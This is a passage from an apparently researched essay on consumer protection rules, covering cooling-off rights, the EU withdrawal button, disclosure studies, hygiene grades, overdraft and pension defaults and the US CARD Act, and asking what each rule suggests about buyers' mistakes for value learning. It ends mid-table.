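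Sovern doubts that the threat of cancellation deters sellers, because buyers almost never cancel. Low use doesn't prove this, since few buyers would need to cancel if the threat made sellers behave. But the threat works only if badly treated buyers would cancel, and few of the Michigan complainants had. The rule does not seem to cost sellers much either. In 2010, 83% of the businesses that responded said the right had cost them nothing or very little, although Amway's lawyer had warned the Senate of the "total destruction of our industry".

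In the 1981 consumer survey, 77% of telephone buyers were very satisfied in states with a cooling-off period for telephone sales, compared with 70% in states without one. The samples were small, though, and people in states without the law were slightly more likely to believe they could cancel.

### The EU withdrawal button

Since 19 June 2026, EU law has required websites and apps to show a clearly labelled withdrawal button wherever an online buyer has a right of withdrawal. The button is meant to remove the effort of cancelling. Andersen's *The EU's New Mandatory "Withdrawal Button"* (2026) traces the duty to a 2023 directive that added Article 11a to the EU's main consumer rights law. The buyer clicks the button, enters her name, order number and email address, and clicks again to confirm, which guards against accidental withdrawals.

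The withdrawal takes effect with that click, and the trader's system must acknowledge it automatically. Crowell & Moring's *From Checkout To Opt-Out* adds that traders may not make customers fill in a survey or click through special offers before withdrawing. The 14-day limit has not changed.

German retailers objected to the withdrawal button, arguing that withdrawing was already easy and that a bot could now place thousands of orders and cancel them all. In a YouGov poll of 2,071 adults in Germany shortly before the button's start date, 79% thought it would make withdrawing easier.

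The early data concern whether shops comply. Halm's *Widerrufsbutton?* (2026) reported in November that the button was missing from the pages checked at almost one in three German shops. Austria was also late. On 7 July, Fürlinger, Yildirim and Holzegger (2026) asked parliament in *Abänderungsantrag* to change the start date in its bill from 19 June to 1 October. Britain, where the American rules originated, is not adopting the button in its own law, according to Stevens & Bolton's *The EU’s new “withdrawal button” is here* (2026).

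This uneven start could help researchers. If withdrawals rise only in shops that add the button, the effort involved had probably stopped some buyers from cancelling. It would be harder to tell how many of the extra withdrawals reversed mistaken purchases. A third of the Germans in the YouGov poll said an easy button would make them more willing to shop online, and some of them would presumably order things they were less sure about.

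## Mandated disclosure

A right to cancel lets a buyer change her mind after she has agreed. Lawmakers also try to prevent the mistake by requiring the seller to give her information before she agrees. Lenders must state the interest rate, and in some cities restaurants must display a hygiene grade in the window. Once she has the information, the buyer may do as she likes.

### How disclosure is supposed to work

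Disclosure duties rest on the flattering assumption that buyers know what they want and reason well but lack some of the facts. Suppose a woman picks a mortgage that she expects to refinance next year, without noticing its heavy penalty for refinancing within two years. If the lender points out the penalty, she will pick another loan.

In the language of planners and reward functions, she chooses the action a with the highest expected reward, given her beliefs b:

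a = argmax E[R(a) | b]

Disclosure changes b but leaves R and the planner unchanged. So if the borrower switches loans after disclosure, the theory implies that her first choice was a mistake by her own standards. The switch would then be an excellent label for a value learner.

To have this effect, a disclosure has to get through five steps. The buyer must notice it, read it, understand it, give it the right weight and act on it. Suppose that 70% of the mistaken buyers who reach each step get past it. The share who correct their choice is then

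0.7⁵ = 17%.

Most buyers may not have been mistaken before the disclosure. If one in five held a false belief that mattered, only 3.4% of all buyers would change their choice. A new form that every reader understood would raise this to 4.8%. A disclosure can therefore work fairly well at every step and still barely affect sales. These percentages are invented, but researchers have measured what happens at several of the steps.

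### Who reads the terms

Software licences are a good test of whether shoppers read disclosures, because a shopper can usually open one with a click. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence, and most of them read at most a small part of it. If 0.2% of mistaken buyers read the disclosure and 70% of those remaining complete each of the last three steps, fewer than one in a thousand would correct her choice.

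Making the licence more prominent hardly helps. Marotta-Wurgler's *Will Increased Disclosure Help?* followed 47,399 households across 81 retailers, comparing sites that merely linked to their terms with sites that made buyers click "I agree" beside them. It counted anyone who kept a licence open for one second as a reader, although the average licence ran to 2,300 words. The "I agree" button raised readership by only about 0.36 percentage points. Her *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* (2012) found that the few people who read a licence were just as likely to buy the software when its terms were one-sided.

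Skipping the licence need not be a mistake. Reading 2,300 words takes about ten minutes, the terms matter only if something goes wrong, and the shopper cannot change them. In the 2009 version of their study, Bakos and colleagues found that people were more likely to open the licences of small companies and of free software, roughly as a sensible person with limited time would, because they had more reason to be suspicious of them.

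Non-readers might also be safe if enough other people read. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde argued in 1979 that a seller who cannot tell careful buyers from careless ones will offer everyone good terms to avoid losing the careful ones. In their numerical example, one informed buyer in three was enough to keep prices competitive. Bakos and colleagues estimated what it would cost a software firm to include maintenance and support, a term that favours buyers. The firm would do better to lose every reader than to offer the term, and probably would even with ten times as many readers. This supports the reply to Epstein that a furniture store gains no customers by dropping a clause that hardly anyone reads. It does not show that licences are unfair, since concern for its reputation may also lead a firm to offer fair terms.

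### What borrowers understand

Borrowers have more reason to study a mortgage form, but many cannot find the main costs on it. For *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures* (2007), a report for the Federal Trade Commission, Lacko and Pappalardo interviewed 36 recent mortgage customers at length and tested forms on more than 800 others. According to Felix Salmon's *How to Improve Mortgage Disclosures* (2007), nearly nine in ten borrowers shown the forms then in use could not identify the correct upfront charges, and two-thirds did not realise that they would pay a substantial penalty for refinancing within two years.

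Lacko and Pappalardo also designed their own form, and people who used it recognised significantly more of the costs. According to *FTC Releases Mortgage Study* (2007), a summary by ALTA, the trade association of American title insurers, both prime and subprime borrowers did better with the new form. It helped most with complicated loans, which people had found hardest to understand.

So the form is partly the cause of poor understanding. But recognising a cost in a test is only the third of the five steps, and the improvement in recognition does not show that the same people would have taken different loans.

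### Whether borrowers act

*Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing* (Bertrand and Morse, 2009) reports a field experiment that measured what borrowers did after reading a disclosure. A national chain of payday lenders gave customers their cash in envelopes with short messages printed on the outside. One message added up the dollar fees on a repeatedly renewed payday loan and compared them with the cost of other borrowing. Another compared annual interest rates, and a third described how long people typically take to repay.

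The dollar message had the clearest effect. Bertrand and Morse found that it reduced the take-up of new payday loans by 11% over the next four months. Accounts of the interest-rate message differ. *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing in the United States*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, reports that the interest-rate message cut the amount borrowed by 16%, compared with 23% for the dollar message. A later paper on credit cards, discussed below, says the interest-rate message had no effect on subsequent borrowing. The accounts may conflict because the amount people borrow and their likelihood of borrowing are different outcomes.

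The dollar message worked, which fits poorly with the theory that buyers lack only facts. Customers already knew the fee for one loan, and in Allcott and colleagues' survey most could predict how often they would borrow again. The envelope showed them the fee multiplied over repeated loans. Bertrand and Morse think this made people think less narrowly about cost, which would mean it corrected how they plan as much as what they believe.

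Even so, 11% is a modest reduction, and it came from one lender that was not trying to counteract it. *Disclosure 2.5* (2013), a post on the credit and bankruptcy blog Credit Slips, warns that the experiment held lenders' behaviour fixed. If a law required such envelopes, lenders might have their staff play down the message.

Disclosure did even less in a much larger experiment in Mexico. For *Are Information Disclosures Effective?* (2017), Seira, Elizondo and Laguna-Müggenburg worked with a bank and the country's banking regulator, and drew 167,190 credit cards from the riskiest third of the bank's customers. These customers paid about 44% a year in interest and owed roughly two months' income on the card. Most did not know their rate, and only 3% of those surveyed claimed to know it exactly. In February 2011 the bank sent randomly chosen customers one of seven messages, in an envelope that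 looked like a monthly statement.

| Message | Effect |
|---|---|
| The customer's own interest rate | None on debt, late payment, or closing or switching cards |
| Months needed to pay off the debt | Slightly more late payment |
| A warning about overconfidence in paying off debt | Debt down about 0.7% |
| "High risk" compared with similar customers | Late payment down 8.2% |
| "Low risk" compared with similar customers | Late payment up 7.6% |

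These effects were small and faded within a month or two. About 11% of accounts were behind on payments in an average month, so a drop of 8.2% is less than one percentage point. The 0.7% fall in debt is about 125 pesos on an average balance of 17,800. The US credit card law of 2009 requires a similar notice about months to pay.

At least some customers must have opened the envelopes, because the risk messages came in the same kind of envelope and changed what some people did. The interest-rate message probably failed after customers opened it. They may have seen the rate and not known whether 44% was high, had no cheaper card to turn to, or found it too much trouble to switch.

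### The case against disclosure as a method

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, law professors at Chicago and Michigan, think results like these show that the whole approach is a failure. They made this argument in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010) and later expanded it into a book. In his summary of the book, Ben-Shahar (2014) writes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

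Ben-Shahar and Schneider trace the failure of mandated disclosure to the politics of passing disclosure laws, the incentives of the businesses that must comply and, above all, people's limited ability to use the information they receive. The political explanation is plausible because, as Seira and colleagues also suggest, a politician can require a notice to avoid a harder decision. A business that doesn't want customers to understand a term has little reason to explain it well.

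Disclosure can do harm by making a bad term look legitimate. Marotta-Wurgler, citing Ben-Shahar and Schneider among others, warns that judges who see a harsh term displayed prominently may assume that a working market produced it and enforce it more readily. In a 2015 essay, Ben-Shahar and Schneider urge policymakers to work out first which problems need regulation, and then which measures would reduce them.

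Critics think they go too far. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* argues that they ignore many situations in which disclosure seems to work. The evidence on credit supports their claim that disclosure usually changes few choices, but their claim that it "cannot be fixed" is hard to reconcile with the better mortgage form or the payday envelopes. Small effects may also be worth having, because printing a sentence on an envelope costs almost nothing.

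Another reply is that disclosure can work through sellers even if few buyers react. In 1981 the US government relaxed enforcement of its loan disclosure rules for finance companies but not for banks. Seira and colleagues describe a study by Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman, which found that borrowers who tended to underestimate interest rates then became more likely to pay extra at finance companies than at banks. The rules had apparently limited what lenders charged these borrowers, though they had no effect on average rates.

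### Restaurant hygiene grades

For years the favourite example of successful disclosure was the hygiene grade in a restaurant window. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens. Within a month the county had voted to make restaurants display the letter grade from their latest inspection, and the rule took effect in January 1998. A grade avoids most of the problems of a licence or a mortgage form because a customer can read it at a glance while deciding where to eat.

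Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, published in 2003, reported three effects:

- Inspection scores rose by about 5%.
- Revenue, which had not responded to hygiene scores before, became about 5% higher at restaurants with an A than at those with a B.
- Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%.

Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grades after Los Angeles did. Even Ben-Shahar and Schneider once treated the Los Angeles grades as a model of simplicity, though they came to doubt the reported 20% drop in hospitalizations for foodborne illness.

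Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found a different cause for the fall in illness. They had believed the earlier result, and reexamined it only while planning a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle. Decades of extra data showed that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before grading began. It peaked around 1994, and its main source seems to have been a single egg ranch. Jin and Leslie's data began in 1995, when the outbreak was already fading, and they compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, including the north, which had escaped it.

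The table shows reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people in Los Angeles and in neighbouring Orange County, which never graded its restaurants.

| Year | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues applied the original statistical model to the other counties of Southern California and found an apparent effect of about the same size, although none of those counties had introduced grades in those years.

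The model had a technical flaw as well. To isolate the effect of the grades, it subtracts the change in other digestive illnesses from the change in foodborne illness, each measured relative to places without the new rule. On a logarithmic scale, foodborne admissions fell by 0.19 in both Los Angeles and the rest of Southern California, while other digestive admissions rose by 0.08 and 0.09. The estimated effect is therefore

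(−0.19 + 0.19) − (0.08 − 0.09) = 0.01,

or practically nothing. But Jin and Leslie's model forced both kinds of illness to follow a single trend outside Los Angeles, which works out as an average fall of 0.05. Its fitted changes for Los Angeles were −0.20 and 0.09, so it gives

(−0.20 + 0.05) − (0.09 + 0.05) = −0.29,

an apparent fall of about a quarter.

Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions in Los Angeles did fall compared with central and northern California. They accepted that the fall was not significant when compared with the rest of southern California, and suggested that the benefits of grading might have spread there. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, found this unlikely. The decline began years before grading did and covered ten counties. If the benefits had spread outwards, Los Angeles should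 have improved first. The outbreak is the better explanation, and there is now little reason to think that the grades reduced illness.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. The rise in scores is harder to interpret without the fall in illness, because Jin and Leslie had used the hospital data to rule out more lenient inspections as the explanation. The revenue finding matters more to a value learner. If customers ignored hygiene until they could see it, some had probably been eating in places they would have avoided had they known.

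*Digitizing Disclosure*, a more recent project with the city of San Francisco and the review site Yelp, supports the same conclusion. It found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp cut purchase intentions by 12% for low-scoring restaurants compared with others. An alert shown only for the worst restaurants cut purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants with an alert were less likely to receive a second one. Simple information at the moment of choice seems to affect where people plan to eat, and it may lead restaurants to clean their kitchens.

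### When the choice stays the same

A borrower who receives a clear statement of her interest rate may keep the loan for different reasons. She may not have read the statement. She may have read it and kept the loan anyway because she needed the money and had no cheaper way to get it. Or she may have understood it but given it less weight than she would on a calmer day. A value learner that treated her choice as an informed preference would be right only in the second case.

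Asking a borrower her loan's interest rate a week after she receives the disclosure statement would help show whether she took it in. If she knows the rate, she may still be either indifferent to the cost or biased about it. More disclosure won't settle whether her choice reflects her preferences (the reward function) or a flaw in how she acts on them (the planner).

A disclosure can work without changing what consumers choose. If a restaurant cleans its kitchen because of the grade in its window, its regulars will keep eating there and get a better meal.

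When a message changes people's choices, the change is good evidence of an earlier mistake only if the message supplied a true and relevant fact, or did a calculation they would have wanted to get right. The Mexican customers who were told they were low risk began to pay late more often. They may have learned something useful about their finances, or the message may have made them careless.

AI assistants could take over the first steps of the chain by noticing, reading and understanding terms for their users. In the invented example, this would raise the share of mistaken buyers who correct their choice from 17% to 49%. Users would still have to weigh what the assistant told them and act on it, and the Mexican interest-rate message may well have failed at one of those steps. The assistant would also need some idea of what a user cares about to decide which few of a licence's 2,300 words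 to mention.

Comparing offers is another task that software can take over. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Assessing the Impact of a Centralized Credit Comparison Platform* describes a trial, involving Mexico's central bank, of a central platform for comparing credit offers. Results are expected in 2027. A borrower who sees a 44% card listed beside a cheaper one no longer has to guess whether 44% is high. If she still keeps the expensive card, ignorance of the alternatives is a less likely reason.

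## Default rules that can be waived and mandatory rules that cannot

Disclosure leaves it to the buyer to act on what she learns. Lawmakers who want a stronger effect can change what happens if she does nothing, or remove an option. The table lists five kinds of rule, from easiest to hardest to override.

| Kind of rule | Example | How a buyer can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Information only | A hygiene grade in a restaurant window | She eats there anyway |
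| Default changed by a click | No overdraft fees on an American debit card | She ticks a box |
| Default changed by a deliberate step | Ireland's new workplace pension | She waits six months, then applies to leave |
| Mandatory term | The right to cancel a doorstep purchase | She can't give up the right, though she need not use it |
| Ban | Payday loans in some American states | She can't lawfully get one there |

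One could read this order as a scale of how confident a legislature is that a choice is a mistake. The legislature would require a notice if it suspected the choice was sometimes a mistake, and ban the choice if it was sure. Cass Sunstein, a law professor who helped popularise "nudges", which steer people without forbidding anything, comes close to this view. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, he allows that people who reject a nudge may have good reasons, but he thinks very strong evidence of error might justify mandates and bans. If lawmakers reason this way, a value learner could infer from the strength of a rule how likely a choice is to be an error.

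### When a ban beats freedom

Let e be the share of choosers who are in error, L the average loss that the choice causes each of them, and G the average benefit to each of the others. A ban spares the first group their losses and costs the second group their benefits. It therefore beats freedom when

eL > (1 − e)G.

Suppose 30 of every 100 people who buy an extended warranty are mistaken and lose $200 each, while the other 70 gain $60 each. A ban would save the first group $6,000 and cost the second $4,200, so buyers as a group would be $1,800 better off.

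Most of these buyers were choosing well. A ban is worthwhile once the share of buyers making a mistake exceeds G/(L + G), which here is 60/260, or 23%. If a mistake cost $2,000 instead of $200, the threshold would fall to about 3%. So even a lawmaker who cares only about buyers' mistakes may ban something she believes is right for 95% of the people who choose it. This is a problem for the confidence reading, because a strict rule may reflect how bad the mistake is more than how common it is.

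A mandatory rule also hurts people who were choosing well. Korobkin (2009), in *Libertarian Welfarism*, gives the example of airbags, which a regulation must require in every car or in none. Requiring them harms buyers who would sensibly have spent the money on a trip.

Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, proposed "asymmetric paternalism", which favours rules that greatly help people who make errors and place little or no burden on everyone else. Someone who believes that most people choose well can support such a rule, since it hardly affects those people. A default rule seems ideal, because anyone with a good reason can opt out.

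Whether it works depends on who does opt out. Let a be the share of mistaken choosers who opt out of the protection, and b the share of the others who do. Ignoring the trouble of opting out, the default's advantage over freedom is

e(1 − a)L − (1 − e)(1 − b)G.

The table applies this to 100 warranty buyers.

| Rule | Losses avoided | Benefits lost | Gain over freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | $6,000 | $4,200 | $1,800 |
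| Default: 10% of the mistaken and 80% of the others opt out | $5,400 | $840 | $4,560 |
| Default: 80% of the mistaken and 20% of the others opt out | $1,200 | $3,360 | −$2,160 |

The first default is much better than a ban, and the second is worse than having no rule. If mistaken people are more likely to opt out than others, a default is never the best of the three options. Mistaken people then make up a larger share of those who opt out than of those who stay protected. If the choice would do more harm than good among those who stay protected, the balance must be even worse among those who opt out, so a ban would be better. If it would do more good than harm among those who stay protected, the default is keeping them from something worthwhile, so having no rule would be better.

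### Defaults and the rules for changing them

Contract lawyers were interested in defaults long before anyone thought of using them to correct mistakes. The obvious default for a gap in a contract is the term most parties would have chosen. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner showed in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* that it can make sense to choose a term the parties would not want. Boardman (2013), in *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law*, defines a penalty default as one that fills the gap in a way at least one party dislikes, so that the parties will reveal information by agreeing on something else.

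The usual example of a penalty default comes from an English case of 1854, in which a mill stood idle because a carrier delivered its broken shaft late. The court held that a carrier isn't liable for unusual losses it had no reason to expect. A miller who wants more protection must therefore tell the carrier what losses a delay would cause, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more. Boardman notes that scholars still dispute which rules, if any, are penalty defaults. A value learner that took every default as an official view of what people should choose would read penalty defaults backwards, because lawmakers want people to opt out of them.

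Any rule that people can waive needs a second rule about how they waive it. Ayres (2012), in *Regulating Opt-Out*, calls these second rules "altering rules". The simplest method is a single click or signature, but it lets people give up a protection without meaning to. Lawmakers can require steps that make people think, test whether they have understood, or let them reverse the change afterwards. Ayres would also allow penalties for parties who use disfavoured methods. A good altering rule reduces mistaken waivers with little effect on people who have good reasons to waive, though any extra step will deter some of them.

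### Overdraft fees

An overdraft is a loan that a bank makes when a customer spends more than she has in her account. Willis (2013), in *When Nudges Fail*, reports that the median debit card overdraft at American banks studied in 2006 was about $20, and the median fee was $27. If the customer repays after a week, the yearly rate is

(27 / 20) × (365 / 7) = 70.4, or about 7,040%.

Three-quarters of customers never overdrew. About 14% did so at least five times a year, and they paid over 90% of the fees.

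Under a US rule that took effect in 2010, banks could charge for overdrafts at cash machines or on one-off card purchases only if the customer had opted in. Regulators cited research suggesting that people are too optimistic about whether they will overdraw, and pension studies showing that people tend to stay with a default. They also added several altering rules, which govern how a default can be waived. Customers had to opt in by a separate act after receiving a short notice containing nothing else, and the bank had to confirm their choice and offer them the same account terms whether or not they opted in.

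The people the protection was meant for were the most likely to waive it. At one large bank, within months of the change, 53% of customers who had overdrawn ten or more times a year had opted in, compared with 41% of those who had overdrawn four to nine times and 21% of those who had overdrawn less often. Across a group of large banks, 15% of all accounts had opted in by the end of 2010.

Willis describes how banks got customers to opt in. They sent out stamped reply cards, put an opt-in button on cash machines and telephoned customers who overdrew often. New customers had to tick one of two boxes, so keeping the default took as much effort as leaving it. Some banks blocked online banking until customers answered. In one survey, almost half of those who opted in said they did it at least partly to stop the marketing, much as Heise's housewife may have signed to get rid of the salesman.

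Suppose frequent overdrafters were mistaken and occasional ones were choosing well. Then a is 0.53 and b is 0.21. The default beats the old system of automatic fees only if total losses from overdrafts are more than 1.7 (0.79/0.47) times the total benefits. In that case, a ban on the fees would be better still.

Opt-in rates are poor evidence of what frequent overdrafters want. When surveyed, over 75% of people who had overdrawn in the past year said they would rather have a card purchase declined than pay $35, as did more than half of those who had overdrawn more than ten times. Ninety per cent said they had overdrawn by mistake. Bank records also show that most people who overdraw have cheaper money available that day, such as unused credit on a card. Still, a customer who overdraws every month knows the fee well and might have opted in because she needs the money, so these findings don't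 prove that any particular customer was wrong to opt in.

Sarin (2019), in *Making Consumer Finance Work*, used data from every American bank and zip code and concluded that the overdraft reform had made consumers better off. This is compatible with Willis's finding, because the rule could have helped consumers while missing most of the possible gain. If overdrafts caused $200 of losses for every $100 of benefits, the default would avoid $94 of the losses and sacrifice $79 of the benefits, for a net gain of $15, while a ban would gain $100.

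Sarin nevertheless opposes a ban and prefers text messages that warn a customer when she is about to incur a fee. These warnings would also help a value learner, because a customer who spends the money despite the warning reveals more about what she wants than one who ticked a box when she opened the account.

### Automatic pensions

Since 2012 British employers have had to enrol most of their staff in a pension. The rule covers employees aged from 22 to state pension age who earn over £10,000 a year. Under the minimum rates in the Department for Work and Pensions' *Workplace pension participation and savings trends statistics*, the worker pays 4% of a band of earnings, the employer adds 3% and tax relief adds 1%. A worker who opts out loses £1 in employer contributions and tax relief for every £1 of her own that she keeps.

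Automatic enrolment in workplace pensions is mandatory for employers, but workers may opt out. According to *Workplace Pensions and Automatic Enrolment*, an official report on employers, they have this right "to preserve individual responsibility for the decision to save". That reason would apply even if the government were certain that opting out was a mistake.

Few workers opt out of a workplace pension when they are enrolled by default. Pensions Age's *AE-eligible workplace pension participation reaches 90%; opt-out rates edge higher* (2026) reports that nine in ten eligible employees were saving in 2025, while 11–12% of new savers opted out, up from 8–10% a year or two earlier. Among all employees, participation rose from less than half in 2012 to 78% in 2020. So perhaps 30% of workers save when saving is the default and don't when it isn't, and their behaviour doesn't show whether they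 want to save.

Workers who opt out of automatic pension enrolment seem to have firmer views than those who stay. In interviews for *Automatic enrolment qualitative research with newborn employers*, workers who stayed had typically spent little time on the decision, while those who opted out had usually thought about it more. ADR UK's *Ethnicity differences in private pension participation after automatic enrolment* finds that employees of Pakistani origin were about 6 percentage points more likely to opt out than white employees, and those of Bangladeshi origin about 14 points, and links this to Islamic religious beliefs. Someone who opts out because of her faith is acting on a preference, and an opt-out should let her do so.

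Willis attributes the contrast with overdrafts to different incentives. In American pension plans, employers and pension providers generally benefit when workers stay enrolled, whereas banks make money when customers leave the overdraft default.

A low opt-out rate can also reflect how hard it is to leave. Ireland began enrolling workers in January 2026, but they could not opt out until a window in July and August (The Irish Times, *The window to opt-out of auto enrolment opens in July*, 2026). About 29,000 of 800,000 workers, or under 4%, then opted out (The Irish Times, *More than 29,000 workers opt out of auto-enrolment pension during two-month window*, 2026). Irish workers may be keener on pensions than British ones, or some may have stopped noticing the deduction by July.

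If not saving was a serious mistake, automatic enrolment should make people much better prepared for retirement. Recent evidence suggests smaller effects. *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025), which covers over 100 American plans and a British panel, found that the gains in saving were large after 12 months but modest after 36, although savings became considerably more equal. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) put the long-run increase in saving across nine American plans at only 0.6% of income. The effect shrinks as people change jobs, withdraw their balances when they leave and opt out of planned increases.

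Part of the explanation is that people who don't save now often save later. In an earlier draft, Choukhmane followed British workers who moved from a firm with automatic enrolment to one without it. They were about 13 percentage points less likely to join the new firm's pension than colleagues who had never been enrolled automatically, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 25 points. This suggests that some people who stayed out of a pension were postponing their saving, which need not be an error.

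Automatic enrolment also affects borrowing. *Does Pension Automatic Enrollment Increase Debt?* (Beshears, Blakstad and colleagues, 2024) measures the effect using Britain's random phase-in of the rule among about 160,000 small employers. Each month of enrolment added £33–£39 to the average worker's pension and £7 to their unsecured debt, so new debt offset about a fifth of the saving. Loan defaults fell slightly, which makes it less likely that the deductions caused many people financial trouble.

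According to Choukhmane's draft, automatic enrolment makes people better off if the policymaker is more patient than the workers or gives extra weight to people on low incomes. If the policymaker values the future exactly as workers do and gives no such extra weight, it doesn't, and workers should have to sign up. So whether 90% participation corrects a mistake depends on a normative assumption about how much the future should count.

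### Other reasons for strict rules

Some mandatory rules exist to protect other people, not to correct the chooser's mistakes. A driver may be happy with cheap brakes, but they endanger anyone she might hit. Sunstein accepts that nudges are not enough when a choice harms others, so lawmakers will use a mandate even if every buyer knows what she is doing.

Lawmakers also use mandatory terms to redistribute money. Average employer pension contributions in the British private sector rose from 3.4% of earnings in 2012 to 5.1% in 2024, according to the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Automatic enrolment* (2026). A legislature could require such payments simply because it wanted workers to have more money. But workers may not keep the full amount. Pensions Expert's *Are employers short-changing staff through auto-enrolment?* describes a study that found employers recovered about half the cost through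 lower pay.

A uniform rule can also redistribute money between buyers. If every seller must include the same protection, buyers who rarely need it help pay for those who often do. In *Personalizing Mandatory Rules in Contract Law*, Ben-Shahar and Porat (2019) propose varying the protection from person to person, partly to remove such subsidies.

Bargaining power is another reason to make a rule mandatory. EU law doesn't let online buyers waive the right of withdrawal, because otherwise sellers could put a waiver in every order form. Buyers can still make the purchase and keep it, so a value learner would be wrong to treat the rule as a confident verdict against online shopping. Power can also shape defaults. Ben-Shahar (2009), in *A Bargaining Power Theory of Default Rules*, suggests that courts should fill some gaps, such as a missing price, with terms that favour the stronger party, since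 the two sides would have agreed to those terms. Such a default would show which party was stronger, but it wouldn't be evidence that anyone had made a mistake.

Administrative burden may explain more than any of these. After studying the overdraft rule, Willis concluded that a default will not protect people when firms oppose it and can reach the customers, at least if the decision is confusing and people are unsure what they want. To make such a default work, regulators would need many more rules about sales pitches and forms, and a ban could be simpler to enforce. A regulator might therefore replace a default with a ban because of what she learned about banks, without changing her view of overdrafts.

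Weak rules are just as hard to interpret. *A Theory of Mandatory Rules* (Zamir and Ayres 2020) attributes the long reliance on disclosure partly to ideological dislike of other regulation and partly to industry's influence over regulators. Voters don't seem to share that dislike. In five studies with 3,103 participants, *Do People Like Mandatory Rules?* (Katz and Zamir 2021) found that people tended to rate mandatory rules above both disclosure and defaults for dealings between suppliers and customers. *Democratic Defaults* (Stone 2026) argues instead that the law lets people set their own terms where it is morally uncertain what justice between them requires. On this view, a waivable rule reflects doubt about what is fair.

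The confidence reading works best within a single rule, where the lawmaker, the sellers and the customers stay the same. The overdraft rule covered card purchases but left banks free to charge automatically for cheques and regular payments. Regulators made this distinction because customers said they would rather have a card purchase declined, but wanted cheques and regular payments to go through, as these often cover rent or a mortgage and a failed payment usually brings a further charge. Here the stricter treatment does follow evidence from customers that they were getting something they didn't want.

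## The US credit card law of 2009

Regulators wrote the opt-in rule for debit card overdrafts, but Congress itself wrote a similar rule for credit cards in the Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure Act (CARD Act), which President Obama signed in May 2009. *Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, 2015) quotes the Act's lead Senate sponsor, Chris Dodd, agreeing with a colleague that the card industry's business model was designed "to induce mistakes and trap consumers into debt". Lawmakers seldom blame consumer mistakes so plainly for the problem they are trying to fix. Economists have since studied the Act using records of most American credit cards.

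### What the Act changed

The provisions took effect in stages between August 2009 and August 2010. The last column of the table gives the error that would best explain each rule, inferred from how the rule works.

| Subject | What the Act requires | Presumed error |
|---|---|---|
| Over-limit fees | The cardholder must agree to them in advance. Banks may charge one per billing cycle, and no more than the amount over the limit | Losing track of the balance |
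| Late fees | At first, up to $25, or $35 if one of the last six payments was also late, and never more than the minimum payment | Forgetting to pay |
| Rate rises | On existing balances, only in a few cases, such as when a payment is 60 days late. None on new purchases in the first year | Borrowing as if today's rate would last |
| Payments | Banks must put them towards the debt with the highest rate first | Not knowing how the bank divides a payment |
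| Under-21s | Banks face restrictions on giving them cards | Inexperience or impatience |
| Monthly statement | It must show the cost of paying only the minimum, and the payment that would clear the debt in 36 months | Underestimating how slowly minimum payments reduce a debt |

The payments rule comes closest to correcting something no borrower would want. Suppose a woman owes $1,000 at 0% on a balance she moved from another card and $1,000 at 20% on new purchases, and she pays $500. She then owes interest of $200 a year if the bank puts the money towards the 0% balance, but $100 if it puts it towards the purchases. The furniture store that sold to Ora Lee Williams also divided payments in a way few buyers would have chosen. Still, a bank might offer 0% on transfers only because it expects to earn interest this way, so a borrower who understood the arrangement could have accepted it.

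Other provisions protect many people who made no mistake. A cardholder may pay late because she has no money until Friday. Someone who knows her bank can raise her rate may still welcome a rule that stops it from doing so after she loses her job. The under-21 rule, like the capacity rules, uses age as a sign of poor judgement, but it sets the threshold at 21 instead of 18.

### Comparing consumer and business cards

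Card fees fell sharply after the Act, but the country was also recovering from a financial crisis, which could have changed how people borrowed and what banks charged. To estimate what would have happened without the Act, Agarwal and colleagues compared consumer cards with small-business cards, which Congress had left out of the law.

Their data came from a federal bank regulator and covered 160 million accounts at eight large banks, month by month from 2008. They expressed each charge as a yearly percentage of the average daily balance, which is what a customer owes, averaged over the days of the month. They then compared the two kinds of card:

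effect of the Act = change on consumer cards − change on business cards

If late fees fell by 3 points on consumer cards and by 1 point on business cards, for example, the estimated effect of the Act would be a fall of 2 points. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if fees on both kinds of card would have changed by the same amount without the Act.

Several facts suggest that consumer and business cards would have continued to follow similar paths without the Act. Banks check the personal credit scores of applicants for both cards, hold them personally liable for the debt, and mostly run both from the same department. Fees, interest and borrowing on the two had moved in parallel before the Act. When the consent rule began in February 2010, over-limit fees on consumer cards dropped almost to zero, while those on business cards continued their earlier trend. The researchers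 also repeated the analysis 1,000 times as if the Act had applied in randomly chosen months, and found that chance was unlikely to explain the real fall in fees.

In another check, they looked at customers with credit scores of 660 or more, whose fees fell only slightly. They found no jump in those customers' interest charges. A jump would have pointed to some cause other than the lost fees.

Because the two cards are similar, a bank might have responded to the Act by raising interest on both, and subtracting one change from the other would then hide the increase.

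### What happened to fees and interest

Before the Act, customers with credit scores below 620 paid 23.3% of their balances a year in fees and 20.6% in interest. The table shows Agarwal and colleagues' estimates of how much the Act saved customers with scores above and below 660, roughly the upper limit of the subprime group.

| | Below 660 | 660 or more |
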